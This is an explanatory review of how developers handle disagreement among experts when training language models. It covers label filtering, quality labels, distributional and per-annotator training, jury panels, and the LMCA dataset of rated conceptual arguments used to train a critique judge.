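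Leaving the decision to one senior expert is cheaper than using a panel, and it can work well if senior experts are more accurate. *Factors affecting the labelling accuracy of brain MRI studies* reports that a model for detecting abnormal scans reached an F1 score of 0.90 when trained on a neuroradiologist's labels and 0.76 when trained on a physician's. However, *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* describes 11 intensive care models, each trained on a different clinician's labels, that agreed only weakly on outside data (average kappa 0.255). The study concludes that a "super expert" more reliable than everyone else may not exist in such settings. It suggests testing how well a model can learn each clinician's labels before seeking consensus. This test would catch clinicians who label erratically but would miss one who consistently applied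 a false rule.

Adjudicators disagree as well. In *CleanPatrick* (2025), three experts judged which labels in a sample of 400 images were wrong, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.42. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) compared two styles of adjudication for finding factual errors in medical texts. Their results matched each other more closely than either matched the first annotators' labels, but their chance-corrected agreement was still low.

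Using a model as the adjudicator doesn't avoid the problem. In *AcuityBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given physicians' conflicting ratings of how urgently patients needed care. In 77 of the 165 disputed cases with a clear leading answer, it chose a different answer. *AcuityBench* takes this as a sign that the model was responding to the reasons for the disagreement and not just following the vote. But the model may also have been wrong in many of those cases, and the count alone isn't enough to tell.

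### Rewriting to a common guideline

Developers can also keep every demonstration and rewrite it to a common standard. *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation* (2025) describes a dataset of solutions that a large model rewrote before SFT. As a check, the researchers had a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, do the rewriting instead. After fine-tuning on the small model's versions, DeepSeek-Math 7B performed better than it had before and better than the small model, so it was not limited to the rewriter's ability. The check doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rewriting and how much from the original solutions.

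*Mind the Gap* (2025) isolates the effect of rewriting, but it rewrites demonstrations to resemble the trained model's own writing rather than to follow a guideline. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 11.4% on five mathematics tests after ordinary SFT and 19.1% after SFT on rewritten data. With DFT, which already weakens the push towards improbable tokens, rewriting raised the average only from 22.5% to 24.1%.

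The second stage of ClinAlign comes closer to a true guideline. Lyu and colleagues condensed their criteria into 119 principles, which physicians refined until they reached consensus. GPT-5.1 then used the principles to write criteria for 16,872 further questions. This applies a few physicians' work to a lot of data, along with their mistakes and omissions. If a guideline advises against operating on frail patients, rewriting every demonstration to follow it would make the surgeon who favours the operation appear to argue against it.

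### Labelling quality instead of deleting

Filtering treats a demonstration as either fit for training or not. Another option is to keep everything and tell the model how good each demonstration is. The developers put a label such as "high" or "low" in front of each one and train with the usual loss, now conditional on the label:

loss = −ln p(expert's next token | label, question and text so far)

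When people use the model, the developers put the label they want in the prompt.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) labelled pretraining text, mainly to reduce undesirable output such as toxic text. OpenChat (2023) used labels in fine-tuning to mark whether GPT-4 or the weaker GPT-3.5 had written a conversation. A label can also name the individual expert.

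For the 100 experts, suppose reviewers rate 40 of the A write-ups, 9 of the B write-ups and 1 of the C write-ups high, and the other 50 low. A model that fits this data perfectly and receives the label "high" will conclude A 80% of the time, B 18% and C 2%. A perfectly fitted model would give the same percentages if the developers had deleted the low-rated half, so in theory labelling favours the same answers as deletion. In practice, labelling has two advantages. The model can still learn vocabulary, facts and methods from the low-rated write-ups, and the developers can reverse their choice by asking for a different label.

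Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tested quality labels at several stages of training. A model scored each document on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and the overall score determined its label, one of five from "low" to "high". In pretraining from scratch, labels raised the average over eight tests from 43.1% to 48.7%. The gains were smaller for SFT, where averages on three datasets rose from 36.5% to 37.7%, 49.2% to 50.0% and 43.7% to 45.4%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to SFT data varying less in quality. The models in the SFT comparison had also used labels in an earlier stage of training, which may account for some of the gain.

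On the third dataset, the average rose further, to 46.1%, when the scoring model compared documents in pairs instead of rating them one at a time. Carefully selected documents get similar ratings, and comparing them in pairs spreads the scores out. Expert write-ups would probably get similar ratings too.

Models sometimes performed better when asked for intermediate quality than for the highest quality. In one set of experiments, the model averaged 53.1% with the label "medium-high", 51.7% with "high" and 46.8% with no label. On a coding test, a model trained on a different dataset scored 44.8% with "medium-low" and 36.0% with "high". Only about 3.5% of that dataset had the top label, and those examples varied little in style. Labels can also affect style as well as quality. In another coding test, the model gave functions longer, more descriptive names when given the label "high", and 58.3%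 of its programs failed to use the name that the test required, compared with 3.9% without a label.

Developers therefore have to choose the label by testing, which requires questions with known answers. Contested questions have no known answers, so "high" will mean whatever the person or model doing the scoring preferred.

Cui and colleagues also compared labelling with deletion by training on only the top one, two or three of five quality levels. Adding the second and third levels consistently improved results on two mathematics tests. With only the top level, performance eventually got worse, probably because the model saw the same few documents too often. All three sets were labelled and none included the two lowest levels, so the experiment shows that strict filtering can discard useful data, but not that the worst data are worth keeping.

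### How strict to be

The best argument for strict filtering is that a small set of demonstrations can be enough. Guha and colleagues point to s1 and LIMO, two hand-curated collections of around 1,000 difficult problems that produced strong reasoning models. In their own experiments, choosing sources selectively also helped. Coding questions from the two best sources gave an average score of 41.3%, against 36.4% for the same number of questions from 16 sources. Strict filtering could also catch errors such as a wrong drug dose, which a model might learn from a single demonstration.

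But models trained on the larger OpenThoughts dataset outperformed those trained on s1 and LIMO, and on many tests they kept improving as the dataset grew to about a million examples. A small set also can't cover much that the model doesn't already know. If a condition occurs in one case in 500, a random set of 1,000 cases has a 14% chance of missing it. An agreement filter would make such gaps more likely if experts disagree more about rare conditions.

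Strict filtering also hides disputes, but keeping all the data doesn't necessarily reveal them. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models scored one response above the other about as decisively when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models had trained on every annotator's label. A developer needs the annotators' original answers to know what a filter removed. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) recommends publishing these alongside the adjudicated labels, which would let others check whether the discarded cases were mostly errors or mostly disputes.

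## Keeping the disagreement in the model

Filtering and adjudication mostly aim to leave one answer per case. If the 100 experts split 50, 30 and 20 because the question is contested, a single answer hides that disagreement, which the user may need to know about. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that reducing people's answers to a single label destroys information about how they vary and forces models to express false confidence on ambiguous items. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) notes that most papers proposing ways to learn from disagreement still test their models against one correct label, so a model gets no credit for predicting the split.

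To keep the disagreement, developers can train a model to output the share of experts who hold each view, or to represent each expert separately so that it can answer as any one of them. The shares don't show which experts hold a view or what else those experts believe.

### Training on the full distribution

In distributional training, the target for each question is the whole spread of the experts' answers. The loss is the average cross-entropy on pooled demonstrations, computed from all the answers to a question at once. For the 100 experts it is

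loss = −0.5 ln q(A) − 0.3 ln q(B) − 0.2 ln q(C)

where q is the model's probability for each answer. A small increase in the model's raw score for an answer changes the loss at the rate q − p, where p is the share of experts who gave that answer. For a model that starts with a third on each answer, the rates are −0.17 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.13 for C, so training raises A, lowers B slightly and lowers C more. All three rates reach zero at 50%, 30% and 20%. If A were the only label, the rates at that point would be −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training would keep moving probability to A until A had nearly all of it.

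Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that drawing one person's label at random in each pass through the data gives the same loss, on average, as training on the full distribution. The random draws only add noise, which increases the expected squared length of the gradient by 1 − Σp². This increase is 0.62 for the 50/30/20 split and zero for a unanimous answer.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained image classifiers on 10,000 small photographs, each with the full distribution of labels people gave it. The loss against those distributions was 0.73 after training on majority votes and 0.51 after training on either the full distributions or randomly drawn labels. Accuracy rose by only about one point, from 85.7% to 86.9% with full distributions, so the benefit was mostly that the classifiers' probabilities matched people's answers more closely.

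In a further test, keeping each randomly drawn label for 50 passes before drawing a new one raised the loss from 0.50 to 0.67. Most datasets of expert write-ups are closer to this condition, since each case has one author and the model sees the same text in every pass. Having a few authors per case helps, but the target is still rough. If five experts are drawn from a group split 50/30/20 among conclusions A, B and C, then in 33% of cases none of the five concludes C, and the target gives C zero probability.

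The benefit of distributional training seems to depend on how ambiguous the items are. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates the benefit of correcting wrong labels from the benefit of using the full distribution. On a set of ambiguous digit images, the full distribution added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy beyond the corrected labels.

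All of this assumes a short list of possible answers. Developers could apply the loss to a write-up's conclusion, but they can't list every possible reasoning trace and the share of experts who would write it. They have to train on each expert's text in turn instead, and the model may then switch between schools of thought partway through an argument.

### Keeping the experts apart

The most direct way to avoid such mixing is to train a separate model for each expert. Full copies take a lot of compute and memory, so developers often train adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to one fixed model. A common kind, LoRA, leaves a large matrix W unchanged and adds a learned correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. For a correction of rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or about 0.4% as many.

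Another option is to train one model on all the experts' demonstrations and label each demonstration with the expert's name instead of its quality. The name specifies which expert to imitate, so the model doesn't have to infer the author from the text. It may still imitate an expert poorly if it was trained on few of that expert's demonstrations.

A third design gives each annotator a separate output layer, or head, on top of a shared network. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, tested it on hate speech, which people judge very differently. Their main dataset has 27,665 social media posts, each labeled by about three of 18 annotators. The shared network, a small language model called BERT, turns a post into a list of numbers, and each head uses that list to predict one annotator's label. Each label trains both the shared network and the head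 of the annotator who gave it.

One argument for this design is that majority votes can be inconsistent. If different annotators see two posts containing the same phrase, one panel may vote that it is hateful and the other that it isn't, even though every annotator has been consistent. In the same way, two similar patients could get different labels only because different doctors were on duty.

| Approach | Predicting the majority label (F1) | Predicting each person's label (F1) | Training time (minutes) |
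|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| A separate model per annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| One shared output layer with an output per annotator | 56.9 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| A separate head per annotator | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

The separate heads did best, even at predicting the majority vote, and took little extra time to train. Separate models did worst at predicting the majority vote, probably because each learned from only one person's labels.

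Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues also measured disagreement among the heads, multiplying the share that predicted yes by the share that predicted no to get a value from 0 to 0.25. This measure tracked disagreement among the human annotators better than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty. It averaged 0.049 when the heads' majority vote was correct and 0.170 when it was wrong, so a developer could send items with high disagreement to a person.

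The advantage largely disappeared on a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts. With all 82 annotators, the heads did worse than majority-vote training on four of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a given emotion, so the heads trained on their labels had no positive examples of it. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better than majority-vote training on four of the six, though the score ranges overlapped.

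Grouping similar people is a compromise between majority voting and modeling each person separately. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) describes a method that clusters annotators by how often they agree and models each cluster. It reports better results than both majority voting and individual models, using fewer resources than training one model per annotator. With experts, the clusters would probably resemble schools of thought, so each cluster's model would reproduce the errors its school shares.

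Prompting an existing model to consider several perspectives takes even fewer resources. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models on hateful, offensive and abusive language. The instruction improved predictions of the majority label, but the models did poorly at reproducing the variety of individual judgments. Adding examples to the prompt often didn't fix this.

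### Choosing a panel at use

Once a model can predict individual experts, someone has to decide whose predictions count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make that an explicit choice. Their system works as follows:

1. The developer specifies a panel, such as six men and six women.
2. The software fills the seats at random with annotators from the dataset who fit the description.
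3. The model predicts how each of them would judge the new item, and the software averages the scores or takes a vote.
4. The software repeats this with many panels of the same composition and reports the median result and how often the verdict changed.

The prediction model works like a film recommendation system. It combines a representation of the text with one for the annotator and one for each group the annotator belongs to. This lets it use labels from similar annotators, which is necessary because most annotators labelled very few items. The training data contained 107,620 comments, each rated by five of 17,280 annotators on a toxicity scale from 0 to 4.

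When predicting one person's rating of a new comment, the jury system was off by 0.61 points on average. A standard model that gave everyone the same prediction was off by 0.90, and a version of the jury system that used only people's groups was off by 0.81. So most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The standard model's error was much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), while the jury system's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

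Gordon and colleagues then asked content moderators to design panels of 12. The 16 usable panels had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset implied, and the panels changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of panel affects classifications, but not that the new classifications were better.

A panel of 12 in roughly the same proportions as the 100 experts would have six members who conclude A, four who conclude B and two who conclude C. Giving two of A's seats to B's supporters would make B the winner, six to four. Gordon and colleagues also compute the smallest change of membership that would reverse a verdict, which a hospital could use to see when a recommendation depends on one or two seats. They let the panel vary with the item, so the panel for a heart case could include more cardiologists.

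The median protects the verdict against bad predictions for a few panel members. It gives little protection if the model is wrong about most members in the same way, which might happen if it has learned too little about how specialists differ from other people.

### Nine experts and a language model

Imitating one expert is difficult even when the expert only gives a score. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B score business proposals as each expert had, using a small number of proposals scored by that expert. AI systems had generated the proposals from patents, and three experts in language processing and six from the IT industry had scored them on technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage.

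They compared prompting with no examples, prompting with a few, fine-tuning a LoRA adapter, and editing the model with AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters to insert a piece of knowledge while trying to leave the rest of the model unchanged. The basic version received a description of the expert's background. Other versions added the expert's stated criteria, either alone or with the expert's reasoning on example proposals. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the expert's score, and by how many percentage points the additions changed the result of editing.

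| Expert | No examples | A few examples | Fine-tuning | Editing | Adding criteria | Adding criteria and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 41.8% | 34.2% | 33.8% | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2% | 43.5% | 43.5% | 31.9% | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3% | 10.9% | 29.1% | 23.3% | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| D | 9.4% | 30.4% | 45.9% | 20.3% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5% | 22.8% | 21.5% | 22.8% | −3.5 | −3.5 |
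| F | 15.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 28.2% | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0% | 19.1% | 31.0% | 31.7% | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4% | 30.3% | 32.8% | 34.4% | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3% | 22.5% | 33.7% | 38.6% | −4.3 | −12.9 |

No method matched any expert even half the time. Random guessing would match about 24% of the time if these experts used the same four- or five-point scales as a related dataset. Prompting without examples averaged 16%, so the model was using the scales differently from the experts. Fine-tuning averaged 33% and editing 29%.

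Fine-tuning beat editing by a wide margin for experts B and D, while editing's wins were mostly small. Lin and colleagues conclude that editing suits experts whose scores are already close to the model's, and that the others need fine-tuning. The small wins are weak evidence for editing. For expert H, the results are consistent with a total of 90 scores for editing and 119 for fine-tuning, which suggests that the two methods were tested on different items.

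More surprisingly, adding an expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely on tacit knowledge, meaning they can apply a standard that they cannot fully put into words. An experienced investor may recognise a weak proposal from a combination of signs that no written rule mentions.

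They also suggest an alternative explanation, that the experts may have described reasons they came up with later, because they filled in the questionnaire after scoring. When the experts rescored some proposals about three months after the original scoring, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. That percentage could come from as few as eight cases, but if experts' standards drift this much, criteria written later may describe a different standard from the one behind the original scores.

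Asking experts to write their criteria before scoring would help separate the two explanations. If those criteria didn't help either, tacit knowledge would be the more likely cause. Another test would be whether a second human expert could reproduce the scores from the criteria.

Another possible explanation is that the editing method handles long descriptions badly. Researchers developed this family of methods to change facts, and a page of scoring advice is a different kind of input. The criteria might still help if the developers put them in the prompt. Seven declines out of nine is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the percentages imply that six of the seven may have been only one to three scores each.

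Accuracy also varied by criterion. Across experts and numbers of edits, it averaged 36% for technical validity, 34% for market size and 33% for specificity, but under 10% for competitive advantage, need validity and innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figures to the outside knowledge or values that judging those criteria requires. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well, since judging it also takes knowledge that isn't in the proposal. The accuracies under 10% are far below random guessing, probably because the model kept giving scores the experts rarely used.

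These results matter for expert write-ups because a write-up is also an expert's account of a judgment. If a physician recognises a diagnosis at once and works out the justification afterwards, a model trained on the write-up learns the justification but may not learn what the physician responded to.

### Following the consensus or the individual

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an automatic judge should follow a group of experts or one expert at a time. Its dataset, PBIG-DATA, has 3,109 scores that experts in language processing, computer science and materials chemistry gave to 307 product ideas on the same six criteria.

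The experts agreed very little on exact scores. Among the language-processing experts, Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works with several raters and ordered scales, ranged from −0.23 for need validity to 0.48 for market size. Agreement looked better when the researchers compared which ideas each expert placed in the top half. They interpret this as experts having consistent but different standards. The comparison is loose, though, because their measure of overlap isn't corrected for chance, and two random halves of a list would score about 0.33.

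The researchers then gave language models up to nine scored examples in the prompt. A personalised judge's examples came from the expert it had to predict, and an aggregate judge's came from other experts. The personalised judges' scores were generally closer to the expert's. With nine examples, they also identified the expert's top half better on five of the six criteria. On technical validity, the overlap was 0.71 for personalised judges and 0.59 for aggregate judges. Aggregate judges did better only on innovativeness, at 0.76 to 0.72.

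In one case, an expert gave an idea for customising medical records software a 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it a 2, while the aggregate judge gave it a 4. Both judges described the idea in much the same way but differed in how much novelty they required. Some of what looks like a different perspective is therefore a difference in strictness, which a personalised judge can pick up. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the personalised judges still did better when the comparison used each expert's top half, which removes differences in strictness.

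The test doesn't show that developers should prefer personalised judges. The judges had to predict an individual's own scores, which favours a judge that has been given some of that individual's scores. The aggregate judge was also given none of the target expert's examples, so it was closer to a judge trained only on other experts than to one trained on a consensus that includes everyone. To find out which judge is more useful, someone would have to check which ideas succeeded.

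### Reasoning models and human disagreement

Many recent models learn to reason by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, such as calculations. This training rewards one correct answer per question, so it might make a model worse at recognising that people disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers.

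One study compared DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models from the same series with conventional models built on the same base models, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. Each model predicted what percentage of people would give a particular label. The four smaller reasoning models were trained with SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning of their own, so most of the comparison tests the effect of imitating such traces.

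On items where people were closely divided, the reasoning models came nearer to the human split than conventional models did in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making the smaller reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. Conventional models did better on these items in 70% of comparisons when prompted to reason step by step, so reasoning itself didn't seem to be the problem. Without examples in the prompt, the average error across datasets and model sizes was about 21 percentage points for conventional models that reasoned first, 25 for the reasoning models and 26 for conventional models that answered directly.

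An error of 25 points is large enough to turn a 40% minority into 15% or 65%. But the test on divided items mostly rewards predictions near 50%. The researchers chose items where the minority was between a third and a half of the annotators, so a program that always answered 50% would be off by at most 17 points and would beat all of those averages.

On 1,000 randomly chosen items per dataset, where people more often agreed, the reasoning models came closer to the human percentages in 62% of comparisons. They were better at identifying which items people disagreed about in only 40% of comparisons, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results suggest that reasoning models predict more lopsided splits, which makes them less accurate when people are divided and more accurate when people mostly agree. The evidence that they are worse at spotting contested questions is weaker.

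Ni and colleagues looked for a cause by reading 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its conventional counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's responses focused on the labelling guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model's responses took people's different backgrounds into account.

Two small models fine-tuned on thousands of human answer distributions did better than the best large model on most of the divided sets. But for chatbot preferences, their predictions barely correlated with how much people disagreed about each item, so they may have done well there just by predicting near-even splits. Developers who want a model to report how experts split should check that it also predicts agreement where experts agree.

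How the developers ask for the split also matters. In 98% of comparisons on divided items, asking a model to state a percentage gave a closer match than sampling ten answers and counting them. The stated percentage is a prediction of what people will say, not the model's confidence in an answer. A model could be right that half of the experts conclude A and still have good reason to think A is wrong.

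### Too little data, copied errors and the choice of whom to imitate

The shortage of data is a serious obstacle to expert-specific models. The hate-speech annotators supplied an average of about 4,800 labels each, and separate models still did worse than one model trained on majority votes. A physician can write far fewer full cases than that. Shared networks, clusters and recommendation methods reduce the problem by using other people's data, but Gordon and colleagues warn that a model can rely too heavily on it. If a cardiologist agrees with colleagues about everything except one treatment, only a handful of write-ups may show the difference. A model that fills the gaps from the colleagues' work will probably erase the disagreement the developers wanted to keep.

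Expert-specific models also copy experts' errors. A model that perfectly imitates a physician who confuses micrograms with milligrams will make the same mistake, and no other expert's answers will cancel it. Developers can offset such errors by combining the models' predictions, perhaps weighted by estimated reliability. But on a contested question, combining them again reduces the disagreement to a vote. It therefore makes sense to remove clear errors before training and build separate models only for experts who still disagree.

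Nobody has a general way to choose which expert a model should imitate for a given user. For the frail patient considering surgery, the model could reasonably follow the surgeon whose view of the risks is closest to the patient's own. But if the patient asks whether a drug is safe with their other medicines, imitating a like-minded expert would only repeat what the patient already believes. The right approach depends on whether the question is open to reasonable disagreement or some of the experts are mistaken, and the developers may not know which.

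Reporting the whole split avoids choosing one expert, but the percentages still depend on which experts the developers hired. A user who reads that 50% of experts favour A may think the figure describes the whole profession, when it describes only one panel. The model could give the best reasons for A, B and C alongside the percentages. Someone would then have to judge which reasons are good, and they couldn't do that by counting the experts behind each conclusion.

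## Training on judgements of arguments instead of conclusions

Experts who disagree about a conclusion may agree on whether an argument about it is good. A physician can accept that a colleague has raised a serious objection to her conclusion, or that a popular argument for it rests on a misread scan. If experts rate such arguments, developers can train a judge, a model that predicts the ratings. They can then use the judge to improve another model's reasoning without first choosing between the disputed conclusions.

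The sequence has five steps:

1. A position text sets out a claim and the case for it. It might be a write-up by one of the 50 experts who conclude A.
2. People or models write critiques of the position, for example that an earlier scan already explains the patient's symptoms.
3. Experts rate each critique against a written standard.
4. The judge trains on these ratings until it can predict them for new critiques.
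5. Another model writes critiques of its own, and the judge's ratings serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Alternatively, developers sample several critiques and keep the one the judge rates highest.

### Questions without an agreed method

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is developing this approach in collaboration with Anthropic. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) explain that they hope AI systems will help people understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI, but that much of this work resembles philosophy, with no experiment or proof to check an answer against. Models are typically worse at such tasks because their training depends on reliable feedback. The team wants to improve models' reasoning on these tasks before they acquire more dangerous capabilities.

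Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) call the skill conceptual reasoning in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They describe a conceptual question as one where nobody has access to the true answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. One example is whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for well-being, is the best moral theory.

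Cooper and colleagues claim that arguments about questions that experts disagree about are easier to evaluate than the answers, especially in context. For example, the objection that utilitarianism breaks down when utilities are infinite is hard to dispute, but it hardly matters to a position text limited to finite cases. A reader can accept both points without deciding whether utilitarianism is right. As evidence, they point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

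The claim is less convincing when a dispute comes down to a single judgement. If a surgeon objects that an operation is too dangerous for a frail patient, how strong a rater finds the objection depends on how much weight the rater gives to the risk of dying in surgery, so the ratings would reproduce the surgeons' disagreement. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with critiques that only deny a contested premise, since raters then have to judge the premise itself.

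### How an expert rates a critique

Experts give each critique seven ratings between 0 and 1, including centrality and strength. Centrality is how much of the position would fail if the claims under attack were false, and strength is how fully the critique refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each has a 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough for Z. Z then has a probability of 75%. Disproving X would lower this to 50%, a third less, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. If the critique only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5, and centrality times strength is about 0.17.

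The other ratings cover correctness, clarity, irrelevant material ("dead weight"), whether the critique sticks to a single issue, and overall quality. To set the overall rating, raters start with the product and adjust it for the critique's other qualities. Appeals to authority add no strength, so a critique that only reports most philosophers' rejection of a view gets a strength of zero. The number of experts who support a conclusion therefore has no direct effect on the ratings.

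One position text is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise only describes somebody's belief, and three experts gave the critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique is directed at the second premise, because if all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated it 0.95, 1 and 1. Someone could agree with these ratings whether or not they think morality can be derived from facts. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the first critique 0.9.

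### LMCA and its raters

The resulting dataset, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), has 560 position texts, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include decision theory, ethics, politics and AI safety. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* describes an earlier version with 951 critiques and reports how far the raters agreed. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and three colleagues each rated 103 to 209 of the same ones. On a combined measure, their ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average. Half of this measure is the difference in overall rating, and the rest is mostly a weighted average of the differences in the other ratings. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from her by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques.

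In a closer test, four to six people rated up to 52 critiques independently and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Their initial ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their final ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. Carelessness may explain much of the initial difference. When one rater, Cooper, rechecked her ratings before seeing anyone else's, their difference from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The averages include each rater's own ratings, which makes the raters appear to agree somewhat more than they did.

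Only three large disagreements remained after the discussion. One was about how to interpret a text, and another was about whether the position already accounted for the critique's point. The third was about a thought experiment that compared a person born without legs to a person whose government removed their legs at birth. The thought experiment was meant to show that both are equally unfree. Before the discussion, raters had also disagreed about how much background knowledge to assume. For instance, a critique may rely on a popular moral view that has well-known problems, and raters must decide whether to count those problems against the critique.

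The most direct support for the method is a single case in which the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. A fuller test would ask the raters for their views on all the conclusions and check whether they disagree more about the conclusions than about the arguments.

The current dataset still relies heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. Beyond one rating per argument, the dataset has 679 additional ratings. At least 150 of these are for the roughly 50 arguments in the validation set, so about 60% or more of all the arguments have only one rating. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* mentions plans for more double ratings. Others have begun to use the data with one person's ratings as the standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models' ratings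 of human-written LMCA critiques with those of a single reference rater, using 747 critiques for some models and a subset of 324 for others.

The raters work together on conceptual research and may have similar standards for what makes an argument good. Second ratings would not remove a bias they share. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. To test for such a bias among the 100 experts, developers could have supporters of A, B and C rate the same arguments. If supporters of A rate arguments for A much higher than everyone else does, the ratings partly reflect agreement with the conclusion.

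### How models score on LMCA

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the main LMCA score as 100 times the Pearson correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings:

r = Σ(m − m̄)(e − ē) / √[Σ(m − m̄)² × Σ(e − ē)²]

Here m is the model's rating of an argument, e is the experts' average rating, and m̄ and ē are the means of m and e over all arguments. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A model that rates every argument 0.2 too high can still score 100, so the score measures how well the model's ratings distinguish better arguments from worse ones, not how strict they are.

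Cooper and colleagues expect even the best possible model to score only about 85 on LMCA, because human ratings are noisy. When they published their results in August 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had 73.6 on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and tests of logical consistency and decision theory make up the rest. Those two tests can add at most 40 points, so Opus 5 must score at least 56 on LMCA. The team reports that the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling, and loosely estimates that models will start to approach it in about a year.

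### A judge trained on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used LMCA ratings to fine-tune Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model. They trained it to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without writing reasoning first. Training it to reason would have required experts to write example reasoning for each critique, which takes far more work than rating it.

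The judge's rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probabilities that the model gives them. If it gives 7 and 8 a probability of 50% each, the rating is 7.5. In training, the target for each digit k is

target(k) ∝ exp[−(k − e)² / 2σ²]

where e is the expert's rating on the same scale and σ sets how widely the target spreads. With e = 7 and σ = 1, for illustration, the target is about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. Near misses therefore cost less than large errors. The target also keeps the model from predicting a middling rating by putting half its probability on each end of the scale.

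The researchers tested the judge by how often it put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighting each mistake by the gap between the expert's ratings. If the expert rated them 0.9 and 0.3, reversing them adds 0.6 to the judge's error, and rating them equally adds 0.3. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways, and the fine-tuned judge beat the original model on new critiques every time. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that wrote out its reasoning.

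Longer training reduced the error further. On one of the five splits, with only 262 critiques in the training set, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the data and to 0.053 after twelve. The researchers tried twelve passes only on that split.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Among critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, the original model rated 29% of the model-written ones and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. The fine-tuned judge rated none of them that high. The original model may have overrated more of the model-written critiques because their style was fluent and confident, or because the dataset's builders had chosen some of them for being overrated by earlier judges.

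The judge may simply have learned to mark down anything that sounded like a language model, since model-written critiques in LMCA are mostly weak, while the long critiques written by the researchers are almost always strong. To check, the researchers reworded the test critiques, and the judge kept its advantage over the original model. Results were less consistent when the critiques were translated into Mandarin. The judge did worse than the original model on two splits, although twelve passes, tested on only one split, cut the Mandarin error from 0.098 to 0.055.

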